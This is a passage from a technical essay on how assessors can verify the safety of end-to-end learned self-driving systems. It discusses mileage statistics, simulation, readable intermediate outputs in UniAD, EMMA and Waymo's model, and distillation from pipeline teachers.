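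Both companies also cite rare situations. In one of Elluswamy's clips, a car ahead spins on a slippery highway, hits the barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla was already braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car reached the barrier, when a simple prediction would have had that car moving out of the way. A clip chosen by the developer can show that a policy is capable of something, but not how often it fails. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, says that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in rare situations, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Waymo replied to Reuters that end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale.

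The most important premise is that safety is a property of behaviour. A car that stops short of a pedestrian was safe in that encounter, whatever its object list contained. Component tests alone might not have prevented the Tempe crash. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says he wants a "behavioral safety case". He says systems that combine learned driving with a rule-based stack often get the worst of both. But he also says Wayve can't simply add more data and hope that hallucinations go away, and that the architecture itself has to be safe by design.

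### ALVINN and DAVE-2

In 1989, Dean Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a road-following network, on simulated road images and then let it steer a test vehicle along a real path. He found that its hidden units developed very different representations under different training conditions, so even in a network this small, the designer had not decided what the units would detect.

In 2016 NVIDIA engineers built DAVE-2, a network that learned to steer from camera images paired with a human driver's steering. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, by Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, reports that the network's early layers came to respond to the edges of the road, although nobody had labelled them. The engineers scored the system by its behaviour, counting each human intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy. They reported about 98% autonomy on a typical drive in New Jersey, which works out at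 about one intervention every five minutes.

### What Tesla's network outputs besides the driving command

Elluswamy argues that an end-to-end network can be readable. According to his 2025 talk, engineers can prompt Tesla's network for the occupied space around the car, other objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, or ask it in plain language why it made a decision. The network can also rebuild the scene as a 3D model made of many small blurred shapes, using a technique called Gaussian splatting. This takes about 220 milliseconds, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). If the car passes too close to a parked vehicle, engineers can open the 3D model and check whether the network misjudged the gap.

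These outputs mostly serve development and debugging. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy says that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is "auxiliary", though it can help the network learn the right actions. In his February 2026 talk, he adds that engineers can attach such outputs during training and detach them when the car drives.

The exception is that, when a situation calls for it and time allows, the network can write out some reasoning and then produce an action consistent with it. Wallstreetcn reports that a small version of this reasoning model already runs in customers' cars. In a later talk of the same title, Elluswamy (2026) says that engineers can make guarantees about rare situations by checking these reasoning traces. That claim is too strong, because the steering may not depend on the parts of the trace that are correct.

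### Wayve's safety map

Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the unfolding traffic situation and identifies safe paths for the vehicle, according to Claims Journal. The map may be a checkpoint, but it is unclear from the description whether the planner has to follow it. An intervention test would settle this, for example by marking the space occupied by a stopped vehicle as safe and checking whether the planned path changes.

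Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points to a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's architecture diagram, but its reporter could find no details of how it works. He suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down how modular their systems are because investors like the idea of a single network. Until Wayve explains what the map's values mean and which parts of the system use them, the map adds little to a safety case.

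### How many miles the argument needs

If behaviour is the evidence, the assessor needs a lot of it. Suppose a car has probability p of a fatal crash in any mile, and the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). The assessor can reject, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the upper bound is

p ≤ 3/n.

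In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a car is at least that safe, a developer needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

A car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. A developer who wants a realistic chance of proving an improvement has to plan for many more miles. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for a type of motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Human drivers would have about ten fatal accidents over the full test distance.

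Wayve's London service opened in September 2026 with 15 licensed cars and a driver on board, according to Antena 3's *Robotaxi a început să circule la Londra*. A Wayve vice president told Ziady (2026), in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*, that the supervised rides would let the company build a safety case and a track record before it removes the drivers. At 100 miles a day per car, the fleet would need about 500 years to reach 275 million miles.

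Tesla doesn't have this problem of scale. In the June 2026 talk, Elluswamy says that over more than 10 billion miles, cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance product, were twice as safe as cars driven manually with active safety features. Human drivers would cause about 109 deaths in that distance at the American rate, so the sample is large enough. But owners decide when to switch the system on, and they are supposed to take over when it errs. Elluswamy's separate figures for highways and other roads partly account for where owners choose to use it, but an assessor still can't tell from a supervised car's crash rate how the policy would do alone.

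### What retraining does to the evidence

The 3/n bound also assumes that the policy stays the same. Retraining a network to fix one behaviour alters parameters that other behaviours depend on. If 275 million miles without a death are spread evenly over ten software releases, the newest release has driven only 27.5 million of them. On those miles alone, the bound is about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. The older miles count only if the assessor has good reason to believe that the new release is no worse.

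A developer of a modular system who replaces a detector must also retest the whole car, but can keep the planner's test results if the new detector stays within the same error limits. Elluswamy argues that training a single large model on all the difficult cases at once avoids the problem of fixing one thing and breaking another. He also accepts that regressions can happen and that evaluation has to catch them before release. His talks contain no figures on how often a retrained network gets worse at something it used to do well.

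### Simulation and more frequent events

Closed-loop simulation reduces the mileage needed by producing rare situations on demand. Suppose the car comes upon a stopped vehicle at short range once in 10,000 miles. If the policy gets through 3,000 independent simulated encounters without a collision, the upper bound on its collision rate is 0.1% per encounter, or one such collision in 10 million miles. Real driving would need 30 million miles to establish the same bound. The developer can also rerun the simulation overnight after each retraining. The bound per mile is valid only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones and the developer knows how often each kind of encounter occurs.

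Tesla's simulator is a neural network that takes the state of the world and an action and produces the next camera images. The driving policy takes the state and produces an action, so the two can run in a loop. Engineers use the simulator to replay old failures on new software and to alter recorded scenes, for example by making a neighbouring car cut in. Elluswamy considers it necessary because a network may score very well on recorded driving and still not perform as well on the road.

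Elluswamy's February 2026 talk also unintentionally shows the weakness of testing in simulation. The simulator recreates a scene in which an earlier version of the policy drove too close to a person walking a dog, but a stop sign is missing. Elluswamy calls the sign unimportant and the pedestrian the detail that matters. He may be right, but a stop sign affects a car's speed, and an assessor would want evidence that its absence didn't make the scene easier. Tesla also trains the simulator on the same fleet data as the policy, so a situation missing from the data is likely to be missing from both.

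The other way to reduce the miles needed is to count events that happen more often than deaths. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance estimates that human drivers have one injury accident per 50,000 hours, so a system would need to drive 150,000 hours without one, or 4.5 million miles at 30 mph. Antena 3 reports that Waymo had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas over 220 million miles. Deaths alone would be too few for such a comparison, because human drivers at the average American rate would cause only two or three over that distance.

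Near misses are even more common. The assessor could record how much room the car leaves each time it stops behind another vehicle. If the margins average 3.75 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, a normal distribution implies a collision in about one stop in 11,000, and this estimate needs only a few hundred stops. But it holds only if collisions are extreme cases of ordinary stopping. If the policy occasionally fails to register a vehicle at all, its margins would look ordinary until it failed to brake for one.

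### A proof about steering in conditions nobody drove

Ghalan and colleagues tried to get more behavioural evidence without more driving. They trained small end-to-end networks to steer a simulated car at 20 mph on a highway and on an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network in clear weather only and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

They begin by working out how large a steering error the car can tolerate. The lane leaves 0.668 m on either side of the car. At speed v and with wheelbase W, a steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by

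y = v²T²Δδ/(2W).

With T = 1.85 s, an error of about 0.84° uses up the whole 0.668 m. Next they take a clear image and a foggy image from the same camera position and define every blend between them:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

An algorithm called CROWN then uses the network's weights to calculate a range that contains the steering for every value of s. The researchers average the steering deviations along the route and compare the worst possible average with the tolerance. On the arterial road, the calculation covers 133 camera positions, allows the fog strength to differ at each one, and takes a few minutes.

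On the highway, the calculation agreed with simulated driving in all six cases that involved fog, night or low sun. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen T = 1.85 s from the highway results. On the arterial road, where they kept that value, it agreed in four cases out of six. The instructive cases are these, with the steering bias as a multiple of the tolerance:

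| Arterial case | Bias at full strength | Worst bias at any single strength | Worst bias if strength varies along the road | Driving at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | Not needed | Left the lane |
| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | Not needed | Left the lane |
| Mixed-trained, fog | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.18 | Stayed in lane |
| Mixed-trained, night | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1.21 | Stayed in lane |

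For the mixed-trained network, the proof fails only if the strength varies from place to place in the most harmful pattern. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to form that exact pattern.

In the first two rows, the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated bias was well within tolerance, and nobody drove the intermediate strengths. The evidence therefore doesn't support Ghalan and colleagues' interpretation of these rows as failures hidden between the test conditions. The method's criterion wrongly passed full strength, and the certificate was refused because of the wider calculation's results for strengths that were never driven. Averaging may explain the error, since a deviation to the left on one bend can cancel a deviation to the right on the next. The recorded images may also miss what the camera sees once the car has started to drift.

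The method shows that an assessor with access to the weights can prove something about a policy that has no checkpoints, but so far the results are narrow. The largest of the four networks has about 100,000 neurons and only steers, while Tesla's takes in roughly two billion input tokens. The proof includes no other traffic, and a blend of two images may not look like half-strength fog.

### Finding the cause of a failure

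Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but says it is difficult to see how it makes decisions, according to Claims Journal. This difficulty matters to a car maker because after a crash it must decide whether to stop the whole fleet, and it must know whether the next release has removed the fault or only changed the conditions that trigger it.

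Kendall answers that engineers now have good tools for understanding deep networks, and that it is naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable enough to trace an outcome to one line of code. He is right that this is too much to ask, but the Tempe investigators needed only the log of classifications and predicted paths.

Behavioural tests can recover some of this. If a car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, engineers can rerun the scene with the vehicle in another colour, at another distance, or absent. A retrained policy that still brakes when the vehicle is absent has probably learned to slow down on that stretch of road rather than for the vehicle. These tests intervene on the scene and need no readable output from the network.

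But engineers can vary only the factors they think of. If glare from a wet road caused the failure, a thousand reruns in dry weather will all pass and the fault will remain. A detection output that went blank during the glare would have pointed to perception immediately. Tesla's engineers evidently find such outputs useful, since Elluswamy recommends them for tracing a wrong action back to what the network failed to recognise.

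## The case for one network with readable stages inside it

Tesla's engineers can detach the readable outputs from their network before the car drives. Builders of structured end-to-end networks instead want such outputs to lie on the path from the sensors to the trajectory. They train the whole network together so that planning can shape what the earlier stages learn, hoping to keep a pipeline's testable stages without losing the information that its fixed interfaces discard. Published research supports part of this hope. In the best-documented network of this kind, connecting the stages improved planning, but the planner could still respond to vehicles that were missing from the network's object list.

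### From camera images to a trajectory in UniAD

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces UniAD, a single network that handles perception, prediction and planning together. Guan and colleagues call UniAD a conceptual turning point because it treats perception and prediction as support for planning rather than as goals in themselves.

An encoder first turns the images from the cameras around the car into a bird's-eye-view grid. The grid has 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, and every cell holds an embedding of 256 numbers, which an assessor can't read.

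The later stages draw information from the grid through queries. A query is another vector of 256 numbers, and it works by attention, a kind of weighted lookup. The network compares the query with each source it consults, gives source i a weight wᵢ that is larger for a better match, and returns

Σ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the information held by that source and the weights add up to one. A source can be a grid cell or another query, which is how one stage passes information to the next.

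Tracking starts with 900 queries that search the grid for objects. A query that finds an object follows it from frame to frame, and the network drops the query only after its confidence has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. The network decodes each of these queries into a class and a 3D box. One extra query represents the car itself. In the mapping stage, 300 queries search for lanes, dividers and crossings, and one more covers the drivable area.

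For motion forecasting, the network combines each object's query with information about the other objects, the map and the area around the object's likely destination. It then predicts six possible paths for the object over the next six seconds and scores each one. The network also includes the car's own query, so the forecast can reflect how the car and surrounding traffic affect each other. The occupancy stage combines the grid with the object queries to predict which cells each object will cover over the next two seconds.

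Planning takes the car's own query, adds a navigation command (left, right or straight on), consults the grid once more, and outputs six points that cover three seconds. When the car drives, a last step adjusts this trajectory τ̂ to the trajectory τ that minimises

λ_coord‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ_obs Σ D(τₜ, Ôₜ).

The first term keeps τ close to the original plan. In the second, D grows as the car approaches cells that the predicted occupancy map Ô marks as occupied. Hu and colleagues set the two weights to 1 and 5.

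In the stopped-vehicle example, an assessor could inspect a box 30 m ahead, six stationary predicted paths, a stationary patch of occupied cells, and a trajectory that slows down. But the grid reaches only 51.2 m from the car. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, that is enough to stop from about 22 m/s (79 km/h). At 30 m/s the car needs 90 m, so even a perfect list of objects within that range would be insufficient on a motorway. UniAD also processed only 1.8 frames per second on a data-centre processor. At that rate, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 8.3 m between frames, more than twice the 3.75 m it had to spare.

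### The joint loss and its weights

Developers train a structured network by adding up the errors of all its stages. The general form is

L = L_plan + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …,

where L_plan is the planning error, L₁, L₂ and so on are the errors of the readable stages, and each λ determines how much a stage counts against planning. Suppose the later stages respond slightly late, so the car drives best if the network places the stopped vehicle at 27 m when it is really at 30 m. If both errors are squared distances, training looks for the reported distance z that minimises

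(z − 27)² + λ(z − 30)²,

and the answer is z = (27 + 30λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0 the network reports 27 m, with λ = 1 it reports 28.5 m, and with λ = 9 it reports 29.7 m. A high weight keeps the checkpoint accurate, and a low one lets planning bend it. Real training would also correct the late response, though perhaps not completely. Joint training can therefore produce by itself the cancelling errors that component tests are meant to expose, and the stage losses hold this in check.

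UniAD sets every λ to 1, so its full loss is

L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occ + L_plan.

The tuning happens inside the five terms.

| Loss | Weights inside it | What they trade |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Class 2, box 0.25 | Naming an object correctly against placing it correctly |
| Mapping | Class 2, two measures of overlap 2 each, box 0.25 | Naming a road element against tracing its shape and position |
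| Motion | Choice of path 0.5, accuracy of path 0.5 | Giving the right future a high score against drawing it precisely |
| Occupancy | Individual cells 5, overlap of whole shapes 1 | Getting most cells right against covering each object well, including small ones |
| Planning | Imitation 1, collision 2.5 | Driving like the recorded human against keeping clear of obstacles |

The class and box errors have different units, so weights of 2 and 0.25 don't mean that the class matters eight times as much as the box. The collision term counts overlap between the planned car and other objects three times: at the car's true size with weight 1, with half a metre added to its length and width with weight 0.4, and with a metre added to each with weight 0.1. Hu and colleagues show a case in which the planner is too cautious about an oncoming vehicle in a dark, narrow street, and suggest that a smaller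 collision weight might help.

UniAD's joint training also doesn't update the layers that process camera images. Hu and colleagues first train tracking and mapping for six passes through the data. They then train all the stages together for 20 passes, but freeze the image network and the grid encoder to save memory. An error in planning can change how the network searches the grid, but not the grid itself. In Tesla's training, by contrast, Elluswamy says the correction travels all the way back to the sensor inputs.

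### What connecting the stages achieved in 2023

Hu and colleagues tested the design by adding and removing stages (ablation) on nuScenes, a public set of recorded city driving. The distance in the table is the average gap between the planned path and the path the human driver took. The collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit something in the recording.

| Version of the network (2023) | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
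|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks as separate branches from shared features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion connected to planning | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All stages connected | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Adding the readable outputs as separate branches made planning slightly worse than having none. Connecting them produced the improvement. This supports the designers' view that the arrangement of the stages matters. It is also evidence, at least in this network, against the idea that side outputs automatically improve driving by enriching the shared features.

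Most of the fall in collisions came with the occupancy stage. Part of that fall may be due to the final correction step, which needs the occupancy map, rather than to better learning. In a separate ablation of the planner, that step reduced the average collision rate from about 0.73% to 0.53%, but increased the distance between the planned position and the human driver's after one second from 0.44 m to 0.54 m. The occupancy map is UniAD's clearest example of a checkpoint that the trajectory depends on, because engineers wrote the formula that uses it.

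The readable outputs lost little accuracy through joint training. The main tracking score rose from 0.348 for tracking alone to 0.358 in the full network, and the lane-mapping score barely moved. The average error in predicted paths rose from 0.710 m to 0.728 m when planning was added to the other stages. But the outputs weren't very accurate. UniAD's tracker had a recall of 0.467 on nuScenes, so it found fewer than half of the labelled objects at the setting used for the score. That was a good result for a camera-only network of this type in 2023, but no assessor could treat the tracker's output as a complete record of what was on the road.

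The planning results are weak evidence of safe driving. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that Hu and colleagues tested UniAD only in open loop, by comparing its plans with recordings. The car never carried out its plans, so the test couldn't show where they would have led or how other traffic would have reacted. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) asks whether a planner can do well in such a test using only data on its own car's motion.

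### What later planners changed

Much of the work after UniAD made the design faster. VAD ran much faster by replacing the dense grids of the scene with vectors, such as lines for lanes and arrows for motion, according to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026). With vectors, an assessor can also measure in metres how far a predicted lane boundary lies from the surveyed one. VADv2 assigns probabilities to a large fixed set of possible manoeuvres, so the assessor can read the probability assigned to braking as well as the final choice. GoalFlow constrains the trajectory with a goal point, which the assessor can also check.

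Other changes made the stages less dependent on one another. *SparseDrive* (2024) describes the scene as a sparse set of objects and map elements, then predicts the motion of other vehicles and plans the car's own motion in parallel. DriveTransformer and PARA-Drive also run tasks in parallel. This saves time, but the planner no longer has a finished prediction to work from. In UniAD, by contrast, the planner starts from a query that has passed through motion forecasting. In a parallel design, a correct forecast of the stopped vehicle's path is closer to a side output than to an input to the plan.

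Recent results still favour joint training. *UniTeD* (2026) compares a unified network with separate perception and planning, using the same kind of planner in both. The unified network scores 2.8 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. *UniTeD* attributes the gain to a wider flow of information and less accumulated error, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

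### EMMA and Waymo's Foundation Model

EMMA, a research model from Waymo, has readable outputs but no readable stages. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, built it on Gemini, Google's language model, and had it express everything except the camera images as text. Engineers give the network one prompt to get a trajectory, a second to get 3D boxes and a third to get the lanes. The trajectory comes from

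trajectory = G(command, past motion, images),

and the boxes come from

boxes = G("detect every object in 3D", images),

where G is the same trained network in both cases. The boxes don't appear in the first formula. EMMA could list the stopped vehicle correctly when asked for boxes and still plan a path through it when asked for a trajectory.

Hwang and colleagues report that training EMMA on trajectories, objects and lanes together improved all three. Along with the trajectory, EMMA can also write text that lists the important objects with their coordinates, describes what they are doing and states a driving decision. Adding this text improved planning by 6.7%. But once training had converged, the order in which the network wrote the text and the trajectory made no significant difference. A trajectory written first can't depend on text that comes after it, so much of the benefit probably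 comes from training on the text rather than using it to plan.

EMMA's result on nuScenes also challenges the case for stage labels, but the test can't settle whether they are worth having. Without any stage labels, EMMA planned paths that were on average 0.32 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.66 m for UniAD in the same table. (UniAD's own paper gives 1.03 m, so figures from the two papers aren't comparable.) Ego-MLP, a simple network that uses the car's own motion and no information about the scene, scored 0.35 m in that table, so a network can nearly match EMMA on this test without any view of the road.

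Hwang and colleagues list obstacles to using EMMA in a real car, including that it needs a lot of computation and can't combine camera data with lidar or radar. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network of this kind is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also says that cameras alone aren't enough.

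The Waymo Foundation Model, which the company described in December 2025, has three large components. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects, semantic attributes and embeddings. A vision-language model trained with Gemini handles rare situations that require wider knowledge. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road where the lane is clear, which should prompt the car to take another route. The encoder and the vision-language model both feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates the car's trajectory.

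The components exchange learned embeddings, and training sends corrections back through all of them. Beside the embeddings, the model produces what Waymo calls "compact, materialized structured representations": objects, semantic attributes and road elements. Waymo gives them three uses:

- **Validation while driving.** Software can compare a proposed trajectory with the listed objects and the road, and a separate layer in the car verifies each trajectory.
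- **Simulation.** Engineers can store a scene as a list of objects, move the stopped vehicle 10 m closer, and run the scene again without recording new sensor data. When they need images or lidar readings, they can generate them from the same list.
- **Feedback.** With object positions, a program can calculate whether a simulated drive ended in a collision and reward or penalise the driving model accordingly.

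Waymo distils smaller models for the car from this large one, and says they mirror its structure. Engineers can also use the objects to test the sensor fusion encoder separately, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov favours a few large components, but says there is no consensus on whether to use only one.

Waymo has documented which readable outputs exist and what it uses them for, but its description gives no accuracy figures for them and no ablation like UniAD's. It also doesn't state clearly what the world decoder takes as input. A slide by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, labels the sensor fusion encoder's output "Objects, sensor embeddings", which suggests that both reach the decoder. Understanding AI's reporter suspects that these objects are learned vectors, one for each thing in the scene. If so, an assessor would have to decode them before checking anything.

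Waymo's low crash rate is evidence about the whole vehicle, not about this network design. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle". He said any claim that earlier safety data still applied would be suspect. His objection is reasonable for miles driven before a change in architecture, but Waymo would still have data from the miles driven since.

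### GM, Bosch and Waabi

General Motors' *Compound AI* (2026), which shares its name with Mobileye's approach, is more explicit about the planner's inputs. It describes a trajectory generator that receives both the shared embeddings and the decoded tracks and map. Guardrails then act directly on the trajectory to enforce physics, drivable space and safety margins. Developers also use the perception outputs in training, to reward progress and penalise collisions and boundary crossings. But if perception misses the stopped vehicle and training has no independent record of it, the network receives no penalty for driving into it.

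GM says the design makes component tests possible, helps engineers trace faults and offers a path to stronger safety assurance. These expectations are reasonable, but GM gives no measurements to support them. It doesn't report how often the guardrails intervene or how the trajectory changes when a decoded track is wrong.

Bosch also wants structured intermediate stages. Yoshida reports that Mathias Pillin, technology chief of Bosch's mobility division, told a conference in Vienna that engineers can train the company's perception, fusion and planning blocks end to end while the interfaces between them adapt. An audience member asked how interpretable those interfaces are, and he gave no clear answer. This matters because an interface that adapts has no fixed specification. After retraining, the same 256 numbers may encode a stopped vehicle differently, so engineers can't test a new planner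 on embeddings saved from the old network. A decoded box keeps its meaning from one release to the next, so engineers can go on scoring perception against the same labelled scenes, but they can't use the boxes alone to test a planner that also needs the embeddings.

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, makes the strongest claims and gives the least detail to support them. *Waabi's Redefining safety* calls its end-to-end trained system "fully interpretable" and says it "can see exactly why a decision was made". In June 2026, Waabi (2026) described it as the industry's only verifiable end-to-end AI system. Waabi gives no method of verification with either statement. According to Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled*, the system is modular and produces readable intermediate representations, so it may well belong to the same family as UniAD.

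Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) describes the company's safety organisation, sign-off procedures and heavy use of simulation. It also says that the truck checks steering and braking commands against approved limits before carrying them out. But it covers perception, localisation, planning and control in only a few sentences, and defines no output that passes between them. Waabi's newer evidence concerns behaviour, such as the company's statement that its system drove a new model of Volvo truck without retraining. That bears on how well the driving generalises, but not on whether anyone can verify the system's parts.

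### When the planner can go round the object list

In all the documented designs, embeddings can carry information about the scene past the object list, so the planner need not rely on a correct list. Let e stand for the embeddings and c for the list that the network decodes from them, so that c = D(e). A planner that receives both, as GM's does, computes

τ = f(c, e) = f(D(e), e).

The right-hand side depends on e alone. Another planner could therefore produce the same trajectory for every scene without using the list, and ordinary driving could not distinguish the two planners. To run an intervention test, the assessor has to delete the stopped vehicle from the list but not from the embeddings. Even then, the result needs some interpretation, because the network has probably never processed a scene in which its two inputs conflict.

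UniAD provides a real example. Its planner uses the bird's-eye-view grid directly. Hu and colleagues show a junction where the tracker at first misses a fast approaching car and never detects a stationary one, yet the planner's attention is strong at both positions. They present this as robustness, since a planner in a conventional pipeline would get no information about a vehicle that its tracker had missed. That may benefit passengers, but it means an assessor can't reliably predict driving errors from errors in the tracker's list, or good driving from a correct list. High attention also doesn't prove that the trajectory depended on those cars.

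Designers' second answer is to use the readable outputs to check or correct the trajectory, whether or not the planner relied on them. UniAD's last step pushes the trajectory away from occupied cells, GM's guardrails enforce safety margins, and Waymo validates trajectories in a separate layer. The assessor then needs to know whether the readable outputs are accurate and whether the check works, but not why the planner produced its path.

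This answer is partly right, but it depends on where the check gets its information. If the list and the trajectory both come from the same encoder, and that encoder fails to register the stopped vehicle, neither the planner nor the check can respond to it. Hu and colleagues show how this can begin in an example where UniAD's tracker misjudges the size of a large white trailer that fills the road. A guardrail that used the tracker's box would calculate its safety margin from the wrong dimensions.

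## Distilling a pipeline into one network while keeping its checkpoints

A working pipeline already computes the quantities an assessor wants to see, so a developer can reuse its readable stages for a new network instead of inventing them. In distillation, the developer trains the network (the student) to reproduce what the pipeline (the teacher) computes. The student may be smaller or faster than the teacher, or use cheaper sensors. Whether it keeps a checkpoint depends largely on which quantities the training loss compares.

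### Actions, intermediate quantities and causal roles

Let x be a scene, a_T(x) the teacher's action and a_S(x) the student's. The simplest form of distillation matches actions by minimising

L_action = Σ ‖a_S(x) − a_T(x)‖

over many scenes. This is behaviour cloning with a machine in place of the human driver.

The trouble for an assessor is that very different computations can produce the same actions. Suppose a pipeline measures the distance d to a stopped vehicle and brakes once d ≤ vt + v²/(2b), which is 26.25 m at 15 m/s. Dividing both sides by v gives

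d/v ≤ t + v/(2b),

or 1.75 s at the same speed. The left side is now the time to contact. A network can estimate it without knowing the distance, by dividing the vehicle's width in the image by the rate at which that width grows. A student that works this way brakes at the same moment as the pipeline for every stopped vehicle. L_action is then zero, although none of the student's activations (the values its units compute) needs to represent distance. The pipeline's checkpoint has disappeared, and no comparison of actions would reveal it.

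Developers can also match the intermediate quantity. Let z_T(x) be the teacher's distance, h(x) a chosen group of the student's activations, and D a small decoder that turns those activations into metres. Training then adds

L_value = Σ ‖D(h(x)) − z_T(x)‖.

The assessor can now compare the network's distance estimate with the actual distance. But the network could compute distance in h and brake based on a time to contact computed elsewhere. Both losses would be zero, and the distance estimate would be accurate but have no influence on the braking.

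This loss also helps an assessor only if the teacher's quantity is readable. *Coaching a Teachable Student* (2023) aligns a camera-based student's internal features with its teacher's bird's-eye-view space, and reports a driving score over 20% better than those of earlier models in the CARLA driving simulator. If the features the student copies are embeddings, the assessor still has to decode them.

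A stricter loss matches the causal role that the quantity plays. It takes two scenes, x and y, and compares what happens in each system when the value from y replaces the value from x:

L_role = Σ ‖a_S(x; h ← h(y)) − a_T(x; z ← z_T(y))‖.

The student that brakes on time to contact would do badly here, because changing its distance activations leaves its braking unchanged.

### Learning by Cheating

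Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, matched actions only. They reasoned that a network that imitates a driver from camera images has to learn to see and to act at the same time, so they separated the two. Their teacher had to learn only to act, because it received the true state of the CARLA simulator as a bird's-eye map. The map had seven yes-or-no layers: road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians, green lights, yellow lights and red lights. Each pixel covered 20 cm, and the cropped map reached about 38 m ahead. The teacher learned from about four hours of driving by the simulator's hand-written autopilot, and it output waypoints, the positions that the car should pass through next.

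The student received one forward camera image I, the car's speed v and a navigation command. Training minimised

Σ ‖P(f_S(I, v)) − f_T(M, v)‖₁,

where M is the true map, f_T and f_S give the teacher's and student's waypoints, and P projects the student's waypoints from the camera image onto the ground. A conventional controller then turned the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake.

Unlike a recording of a driver, a software teacher can give the right waypoints for all four commands in the same scene (follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight) and label any situation the student gets into through its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each ability in a town and weather that the student had not encountered in training.

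| How the student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| From the autopilot's driving directly | 20% |
| From the teacher, one command per recorded scene | 16% |
| From the teacher, also in situations the student reached itself | 64% |
| From the teacher, all four commands per recorded scene | 96% |
| From the teacher, with both additions | 100% |

The 100% result could include runs with collisions or red-light violations, because this benchmark didn't count either as a failure. On a second benchmark, which failed any run with a serious enough collision, the student completed 85% of routes in dense traffic.

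An assessor of the finished student can check only the waypoints, which amount to a trajectory. The map would have been an excellent checkpoint, but only the teacher has it. The assessor could delete a stopped vehicle from the map and see whether the teacher's waypoints spread out again, but this intervention would test the teacher and show only what the student was supposed to copy.

Chen and colleagues also tried to keep the map. They trained one network to predict it from the camera image and another to drive from the prediction alone. This version completed 30% to 39% of routes, or 58% to 65% after they added recordings with disturbed driving. The predicted maps had looked good on recorded data, but once the car was driving, slightly unfamiliar images produced wrong maps, and the second network failed.

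That result counts against explicit checkpoints, but less than the gap to 100% suggests. The teacher never corrected the map version in situations it had reached itself. The student that learned all four commands from recorded scenes is a closer comparison, and it still completed 96% of routes in the new town and weather, against 62% for the better map version. The map loss also penalised errors equally at every pixel, whether the pixel showed a pedestrian in the lane or a distant kerb. Nobody trained the map and the driving together, which builders of structured networks would consider the obvious remedy.

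Distilling from a teacher with perfect information creates a further problem for checkpoints. Guan and colleagues list the mismatch between learner and expert among the field's open challenges. Suppose a child stands behind a parked van. The teacher's map shows the child and the teacher slows down, but the student's camera shows only the van. A student that copies the action may learn to slow down near parked vans, which is sensible. But training it to copy the map as well would teach it to mark a child that its camera can't detect, giving the assessor a checkpoint that mixes measurements with guesses.

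### Hydra-MDP and its rule scores

*Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a student network whose scores can be inspected as well as its path. The network uses camera and lidar data to assess a fixed list of up to 8,192 candidate trajectories, each four seconds long. The researchers obtained these candidates by clustering 700,000 recorded trajectories. For each candidate, the network predicts how closely it resembles what a human driver would do, along with five rule scores for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, keeping enough time to collision, comfort, and progress.

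Human recordings supply the target for the first prediction. For the rule scores, the teacher is a simulator that runs every candidate through every training scene with the true positions of everything in it. If ŝ is the simulator's score and s the student's prediction, the loss is

−[ŝ log s + (1 − ŝ) log(1 − s)],

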